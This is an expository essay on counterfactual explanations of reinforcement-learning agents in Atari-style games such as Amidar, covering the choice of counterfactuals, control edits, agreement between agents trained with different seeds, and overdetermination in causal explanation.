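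Some participants rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail in that way. Others decided that the agent was "scared of the big enemies", although its behaviour was much simpler. A counterfactual that mentions an enemy may encourage such interpretations, since people readily add a motive.

### Choosing which counterfactual to show

In the invented Amidar example, three different edits made the agent go north. A real state could have hundreds of such edits, including large changes to one feature and small changes to several. The explanation based on each edit might be true, but the explanations suggest different reasons for the move.

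Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle from philosophy. Some flowers die because nobody watered them. They would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people name the gardener as the cause, presumably because watering them was the gardener's job. A causal model that records only what would have saved the flowers treats the two alike. Druce and colleagues consider ranking such alternatives automatically an unsolved problem.

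Researchers have proposed several criteria, and they often conflict:

- **Closeness** favours the smallest overall change. Measured in pixels, it can favour adversarial noise.
- **Few changes** favours altering one feature over altering several, even if the single change is large.
- **Plausibility** excludes states that break the rules of the environment, such as a Seaquest screen with two submarines.
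- **Reachability** favours states that the agent could get to by taking a few actions.

Requiring reachability would rule out the original example from Amidar, since a board with a missing enemy is unreachable. The nearest reachable alternative might be one where the agent arrives at the junction a second later, after the enemy has passed. But the time and possibly the filled segments would differ too, so the comparison would no longer isolate the enemy's effect.

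Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, measured some of these trade-offs in a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. They compared GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER, which searches through sequences of actions in the environment. One version searches possible futures, and another changes the agent's past actions.

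| Method | Plausible results | Features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under a millisecond |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER, future actions | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER, past actions | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training before it could produce any explanations. Even the best method changed almost a third of the 38 features, which is a lot for a person to take in. Each method returned only one explanation per state, so a user would not learn that other edits could also have changed the decision.

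People don't always prefer the closest alternative. In a pilot with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the counterfactual participants preferred matched the closest one in only 63.81% of cases. A model developed after a second study, in which 41 people considered credit applications, predicted preferences with 84.37% accuracy. Preferences about loans may not carry over to games, and the explanation people like best isn't necessarily the most informative about an agent.

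Researchers also have to choose which moves to explain and which alternative action to consider. Olson and colleagues picked moves where the agent's probabilities were spread across several actions. For each move, they found the smallest change that would lead the agent to each alternative action, then showed the alternative that needed the largest change, because many of the others left the picture looking the same. That makes sense for a user study, but it means the explanation doesn't show the smallest edit that would have changed the agent's action.

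### How widely researchers have tested these methods

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers work up to 2024, lists 54 papers that explain a move by the features of a state. Only five of them use a counterfactual state, including papers by Olson, Huber and Druce and their colleagues, while 32 use saliency maps. Another six papers use counterfactual sequences of actions.

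The survey covered 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which 55 included a user study and 55 compared their explanations with another method's. Gajcin and colleagues write that researchers had previously applied counterfactual explanations only to simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. They extended the range of tasks by testing on bike sharing, but without human participants.

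## Why a response to an altered state may not explain the original choice

Druce and colleagues built software to explain their Amidar agent's moves by posing alternatives, such as a board without the nearby enemy. The software failed because the agent did not react consistently to these changes. They first suspected a fault in the software, but after much debugging they tested the agent itself on altered boards and saw its score collapse. They concluded that its actions were "fundamentally unexplainable". If they are right, altering the game can reveal that an agent like this one behaves inconsistently, but cannot explain any of its actions.

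### The script argument

Their reasoning can be laid out in five steps:

1. To explain a move is to say which natural variations of the circumstances would have led the agent to move differently.
2. This agent did not react consistently to such variations, and it scored badly on altered boards.
3. It had therefore memorised good choices for some states and had no general rule for judging choices in others.
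4. The only answer to "why did it do that here?" is that this is the action it learned for this state, just as an actor leaves the room because the script says so.
5. Its actions therefore have no explanation.

Most philosophers who study causes would accept the first step. Woodward (1997), for example, holds that explaining something means showing how it would have differed if other things had differed. He adds that this relation must hold when various other conditions change.

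The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5, because an actor who follows a script still responds to cues. If the actor's cue to leave is the word "goodbye", cutting that word keeps the actor on stage, whatever the set looks like and whoever speaks the line. This dependence on the cue explains the exit, but it has nothing to do with the character's anger.

An agent that has memorised a route needs some cue to its position on the route. The displayed score may be such a cue in Amidar, because when Atrey and colleagues changed only the score, their agent, trained with A2C, played differently. If the agent turned west whenever the score was 41, regardless of where the enemies were, then "it turned west because the score was 41" would be a true explanation, though an odd one. Atrey and colleagues also warn that an agent may represent the game in terms quite different from the variables in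 the game's code.

The evidence from Druce and colleagues therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that nobody could explain this agent's moves in terms of enemies and unvisited patches, the features the researchers expected to matter. The agent could have reacted erratically to those features but very regularly to something the researchers never varied.

Their argument does hold if there is no stable dependence. Suppose that removing the enemy sends the agent north when the score is 41, south when it is 42, and makes no difference when it is 43. These are facts about the network, but Woodward's requirement of stability is a good reason not to call such a list of outputs an explanation. Stability comes in degrees, though, and a cue that affects the agent's turn at one junction under many conditions can explain that turn even if it has no effect elsewhere on the board.

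A researcher can delete an enemy from Amidar, which answers another possible objection, that the comparison concerns something that could never happen because no joystick move can remove an enemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a similar problem with the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Any physical process that shifted the moon might also disturb the tides in other ways, so an experiment that isolates the moon's gravity may be impossible. The claim still makes sense because Newton's theory predicts what would happen if the moon's pull alone were different. Running the agent in the altered game gives an even more direct answer.

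In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) applies this view of causes to the outputs of trained models. An input is a cause of the output if some change to it would change the output while the other inputs keep their actual values. By this standard, a true counterfactual about the model always identifies a real cause, either a single input or a group of inputs that together form one. If deleting the enemy makes the agent go north instead of west, the enemy was a cause of the agent's move west.

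That standard is easy to meet, since a faint pattern of noise that flips the action would also meet it. Someone who hears that the agent turned because of the enemy will usually take this to mean that the agent responded to the danger, which is a stronger claim.

An altered state might support three kinds of claim about an agent, and evidence for one kind can be useless for another. Claims about competence describe how well the agent plays from certain states. Claims about reliance describe which cues, such as an enemy's position, its choices consistently depend on. Claims about the reason for one move describe what caused it, for example that a particular enemy made the agent turn at a particular junction.

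### When the action changes because the screen is new

Training adjusts a network's outputs only for the kinds of screen the agent meets. On other screens the network still ranks the actions, but training has done nothing to make that ranking sensible. If an agent turns at a junction but goes straight on when one of five enemies is deleted, it may have changed course because the danger is gone. Or the board with four enemies may be unfamiliar and have disrupted the ranking. With five possible moves, including standing still, a random choice would match the prediction "straight on" one time in five.

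The Amidar results give some reason to think that an agent's response to an altered state may not explain its original choice. The agent that Witty and colleagues tested mostly stood still after two very different edits, prefilling segments and moving the player. Neither edit gives a player a reason to stop, so the agent seems to have been reacting to unfamiliar screens in general rather than to the specific changes.

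The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for an intervention, which rule out confusions of this kind. Applied to deleting an enemy and recording the agent's action, they are:

- The deletion alone decides whether the enemy is there.
- The deletion affects the action only through the enemy's absence.
- Nothing that prompted the deletion also affects the action. A researcher who deleted enemies only when the player was trapped would break this condition.
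- The other causes of the action stay as they were.

The encyclopedia illustrates the second condition with a drug that has no chemical effect on recovery. Patients who take it may still recover faster because of a placebo effect. Similarly, deleting the enemy can change the agent's action by making the screen unfamiliar. If the claim is that the agent turned in response to danger, this is a second route by which the deletion affects its action. The enemy's presence was still a cause of the turn in Baron's broad sense, since removing the enemy is what made the screen unfamiliar.

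Drug trials deal with this problem by giving some patients a placebo. Similarly, a researcher can make an edit that leaves the screen about as unfamiliar as the original edit did but should not matter to a player that avoids enemies. In Amidar, the researcher could delete a different enemy on the far side of the board. Enemies follow a timetable, so the researcher can pick one that will not come near the player for some time.

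Suppose two agents each turn away from an enemy at 100 junctions. The researcher returns to every junction, makes one of the two deletions, and counts how often the agent now goes straight on. These numbers are invented:

| Edit | Agent A goes straight on | Agent B goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the enemy ahead | 62 | 62 |
| Delete a distant enemy | 57 | 8 |
| Difference | 5 | 54 |

Agent B responds specifically to the enemy ahead. In the second row, agent A changes course almost as often when the deleted enemy posed no threat, and the remaining difference of 5 could be chance. From the first row alone, both agents would appear to dodge enemies.

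It is hard to make the two edits equally unfamiliar to the agent. Matching the number of changed pixels is a start, and deleting either of two enemies of the same size does that. A researcher could also compare how far each edit moves the values in the network's last layer, as Witty and colleagues did for their edited boards. But if the agent does respond to nearby enemies, deleting one should move those values more than deleting a distant one. A control that moves them equally far could then be a much stranger edit, which would hide a real effect. It is safer to try several controls and see how widely the results vary.

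A control edit has to be irrelevant to the network as well as to the game. Changing the displayed score, for example, would have been a bad control for Atrey and colleagues' agent, because almost any other edit would have looked unimportant by comparison.

Some studies have come close to this design. Beylier and colleagues included a similar control when they recoloured Breakout's bricks. A study of agreement among trained agents, described below, includes a Space Invaders edit that turns the shield pictures upside down without changing the protection they give. This edit has its own row in the paper's colour charts, but the numerical tables average it with the 87 other edits.

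A claim about competence doesn't need this control, because an agent that plays badly on a board with one segment filled plays badly there whether the cause is the segment or the unfamiliar screen. The control is necessary for claims about reliance, and agent B would pass it.

To explain one particular move, the researcher has to make the comparison at the junction where the agent made it. In the earlier invented example, the agent preferred west to north by 0.7. Removing the enemy ahead made it prefer north by 0.7 instead, while removing a distant enemy left the gap unchanged. If twenty harmless edits to the same frame also barely changed the gap, that would be good evidence that the agent turned because of the enemy ahead.

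### Agents trained alike that respond differently

If training does not determine how a network responds to an altered screen, the response may depend on something incidental, such as the network's random initial weights. Two agents trained in the same way could then respond differently to the same edit.

In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents trained in the same way act alike when a state is edited. With each of eight algorithms, they trained eleven agents, differing only in random seed, on Toybox's versions of Amidar, Breakout and Space Invaders. They took 30 states from a game played by one agent, edited each state in 70 ways for Amidar, 39 for Breakout and 88 for Space Invaders, and compared the actions of the other ten agents. Most edits were small, such as removing one tile of track or one alien,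 and a person could easily have kept playing.

Their measure, *R*, is 1 when all the agents choose the same action and falls as their choices spread out:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}_t}{\log_2 N}\right)$$

*N* is the number of agents, here ten. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a set of probability distributions differ. Each agent contributes one action per comparison, so the divergence reduces to

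$$\mathrm{JSD} = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where *p*ₐ is the share of agents that chose action *a*. For agents that choose partly at random, Avery and colleagues repeat the comparison *T* = 30 times and average the results. For agents that always take their highest-valued action, once is enough.

If seven of ten agents go west and three go north, the divergence is 0.88 and *R* is 0.73. *R* is 0.70 if the agents split evenly between two actions, and 0 if all ten choose different actions. The possible range of *R* therefore depends on how many actions a game has. If ten agents chose completely at random, *R* would average about 0.23 in Amidar (ten actions), 0.47 in Breakout (four) and 0.35 in Space Invaders (six).

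The table shows average agreement after 10 million frames of training, before and after the edits. Double DQN, C51 and Rainbow are extended versions of the DQN, while VQN and VSARSA are much simpler methods that also learn action values.

| Algorithm | Amidar | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.332 → 0.582 | 0.626 → 0.617 | 0.465 → 0.358 |
| Double DQN | 0.349 → 0.600 | 0.570 → 0.615 | 0.486 → 0.423 |
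| C51 | 0.262 → 0.307 | 0.549 → 0.563 | 0.512 → 0.468 |
| Rainbow | 0.321 → 0.368 | 0.512 → 0.495 | 0.511 → 0.636 |
| A2C | 0.335 → 0.414 | 0.733 → 0.666 | 0.435 → 0.379 |
| PPO | 0.286 → 0.267 | 0.497 → 0.509 | 0.422 → 0.324 |
| VSARSA | 0.995 → 0.999 | 1.000 → 0.999 | 0.709 → 0.775 |
| VQN | 1.000 → 0.998 | 0.633 → 0.680 | 0.811 → 0.937 |

The DQNs in Space Invaders agreed in ordinary states and diverged in altered ones, as one might expect of agents trained alike. After the edits, they agreed about as much as agents choosing at random. But most of the better-performing algorithms showed only modest agreement even before the edits. One reason may be that the unedited states came from another agent's game, so the ten agents being compared may never have visited them.

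In Amidar, agreement among DQNs rose from 0.332 to 0.582 after the edits, the opposite of the expected pattern. Avery and colleagues note that edits raise agreement in some states and lower it in others, but they do not explain this increase. Early in training, after 50,000 frames, the DQNs agreed almost perfectly because they all kept choosing the same default action. Trained agents may also fall back on a common default when an edit makes the screen unfamiliar, which would raise agreement without the agents sharing any good reason for the action. A list of the actions they chose would show whether this happened.

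High agreement does not indicate skill either. VSARSA and VQN generally had the highest agreement but consistently low scores, whereas Rainbow had a relatively high score in Space Invaders and fairly high agreement.

The low figures for PPO and A2C are hard to interpret because these agents sample their actions from a probability distribution, and the measure counts that randomness as disagreement between agents. Ten identical copies of an agent that goes west half the time and north half the time would average only about 0.72.

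An edit can also affect agents in the same way even when they chose different actions before it. Suppose an enemy blocks the way north, and five agents go around it to the west and five to the east. When the enemy disappears, all ten go north. Their agreement before the edit was only 0.70, but the enemy affected all of them in the same way. Agents can easily share a strategy while choosing different actions in a maze with several equally good routes, although Avery and colleagues consider this implausible. A better test for explanations would compare each agent's action before and after the edit and check whether the changes match.

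Avery and colleagues argue that low agreement makes counterfactual explanations invalid. In their example, a stop sign appears to make a self-driving car stop, but cars trained in the same way might stop, drive on or turn right. This is a good objection to the claim that cars trained by this method stop for stop signs, but not to the claim that one particular car stopped because of the sign, which depends only on that car's network. Druce and colleagues wanted to explain the moves of one trained agent, so disagreement among other agents would not by itself have made their explanations false. It matters more to someone who plans to retrain the agent, since the old explanation may not fit the new version.

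Recent work on language models has found similar variation between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies that can decline to act, and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on the factor of interest compared with control perturbations. For one training objective, three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its run, so a researcher who had trained only one seed could have been confident that the effect was positive or that it was negative, depending on the seed.

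*LocusRL* (2026), which tested changes to the training of agents that play Connect Four, found that an average can hide differences between seeds. One comparison across seven new seeds produced two gains, two losses and three ties. The average change was −0.24 percentage points, which looks like no effect, but individual changes ranged from −17.22 to +16.67 points.

These studies changed the training or tested a different kind of policy, so they provide no direct evidence about Amidar, but they do show why researchers should specify which agents a finding about reliance covers. An edit can establish that one agent relies on the opponent's paddle in Pong, but a researcher needs to test several separately trained DQNs to show that DQNs in general rely on it.

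### A whole game's score and a single move

Druce and colleagues found individual moves puzzling, but the evidence that convinced them was a set of scores. A score combines the consequences of hundreds of actions, so a large drop does not show which actions changed.

Suppose an agent normally collects 60 points, and a researcher wants to explain why it turns at a junction at step 300. When the researcher removes an enemy at the start, the agent gets stuck at step 40 with 5 points. This run contains no information about the turn, because the agent never reached the junction. If the researcher instead loads the state just before the turn and removes the enemy then, the agent might turn exactly as before. The enemy would then be an unlikely reason for the turn, even though removing it at the start cut the score by more than 90%.

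An unchanged score can mislead in the other direction. After the enemy disappears, the agent might go north instead of west, take a different route around the same block and still finish with 60 points. The final score would not show that the original move depended on the enemy's presence.

Even counting actions instead of points leaves a gap between the general and the particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition of causal effect that makes this clear. The effect of changing *X* from *x′* to *x* is

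$$Y_{do(x),B} - Y_{do(x'),B}$$

where *Y* is the outcome and *B* stands for the background circumstances. For a move in Amidar, *B* includes the player's position, the filled segments, the other enemies and the recent frames. *Y* could be the network's preference for west over north, which makes the subtraction meaningful. An average over many junctions mixes many versions of *B*, while an explanation of one turn needs the version in which the turn took place.

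The collapse in score is therefore good evidence about the agent's competence, which scores measure. It is weaker evidence about what the agent relies on, because one bad early choice can ruin an otherwise unaffected route. It doesn't support any conclusion about why the agent made a particular turn. Step 2 of the script argument uses both the collapse in score and the agent's inconsistent reactions, but only the reactions are direct evidence about whether its moves have explanations. Druce and colleagues describe those reactions in one sentence and give no figures.

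Recording individual moves takes little extra work, because the software that records the score can also record the action and the network's estimates. Deciding how long to watch is harder. One action covers only four frames, and an agent might hesitate for a step before taking the same turn. A researcher could count the first exit the agent takes from a junction instead of its first action, as long as they set that rule before the test.

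### When two enemies block the same path

An edit can change the action for the wrong reason, but it can also leave the action unchanged even though the removed object mattered.

Suppose two enemies, A and B, stand one behind the other in the corridor to the north, and the agent turns west. The invented values below show its estimates with and without them:

| Enemies in the corridor | West | North | Choice |
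|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8.2 | 5.0 | West |
| Only A | 8.2 | 5.4 | West |
| Only B | 8.2 | 5.3 | West |
| Neither | 8.3 | 9.1 | North |

When two enemies block an agent's way and either would be enough to make it turn, deleting just one doesn't change what the agent does. A researcher who tried one deletion at a time would conclude that neither enemy had anything to do with the turn. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

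Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2005 that covers such cases. Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, not what tends to cause events of that kind. Roughly, enemy A was a cause of the turn if removing A would change the action under some setting of the other variables that the definition allows. It allows a setting without B here because the agent still turns west when B is gone and A remains. Removing A as well makes the agent go north, so A was a cause. The same reasoning applies to B.

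Baron describes this slightly differently. If B is held at its actual value, present, then A alone is not a cause. But the two enemies together are a cause, so Baron would call each of them part of a cause. Both accounts lead someone trying to understand the agent to the same experiment, deleting the enemies separately and then together.

A related problem arises when a backup takes over only if the first cause is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from genetics, in which one group of genes produces a trait and a second group becomes active only if the first is switched off. Switching off only the first group therefore leaves the trait in place. To reveal the first group's role, a geneticist keeps the second group inactive and then varies the first.

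An Amidar agent could have a backup of this kind. It might normally turn because of the enemy ahead, but make the same turn because of the displayed score if the enemy were absent. These cues vary together in a game that always runs the same way, so training gives the network no reason to rely on just one. A researcher could prevent the agent from using the score as a cue, for example by fixing the display at one value, and then compare runs with and without the enemy.

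The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Five enemies can be removed in 31 different combinations, which is manageable, but there are 3,828 ways to fill two of Amidar's 88 segments. Each extra edit also makes the screen less familiar to the agent, so a test that removes two objects needs a control that also removes two, such as two distant enemies.

Methods that search for the smallest change do not solve this problem. They might find the double deletion in the table, but they can leave out larger changes once they find a small one that works. Baron gives the example of a bank whose loan model uses race. If the bank measures distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income, every statement in the explanation will be true, but it will mention income and never race. Baron therefore recommends directly checking the inputs that an explanation leaves out,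 including in combination, instead of assuming that the explanation is complete.

A failed deletion therefore does not affect claims about competence, since the agent plays as well or as badly as before. It is poor evidence that the agent did not rely on what was deleted until the researcher has ruled out likely backups. For the turn west, the four rows of the table are enough to conclude that the two enemies kept the agent out of the northern corridor and that either one alone would have done so, provided that removing two harmless enemies does not also send it north.
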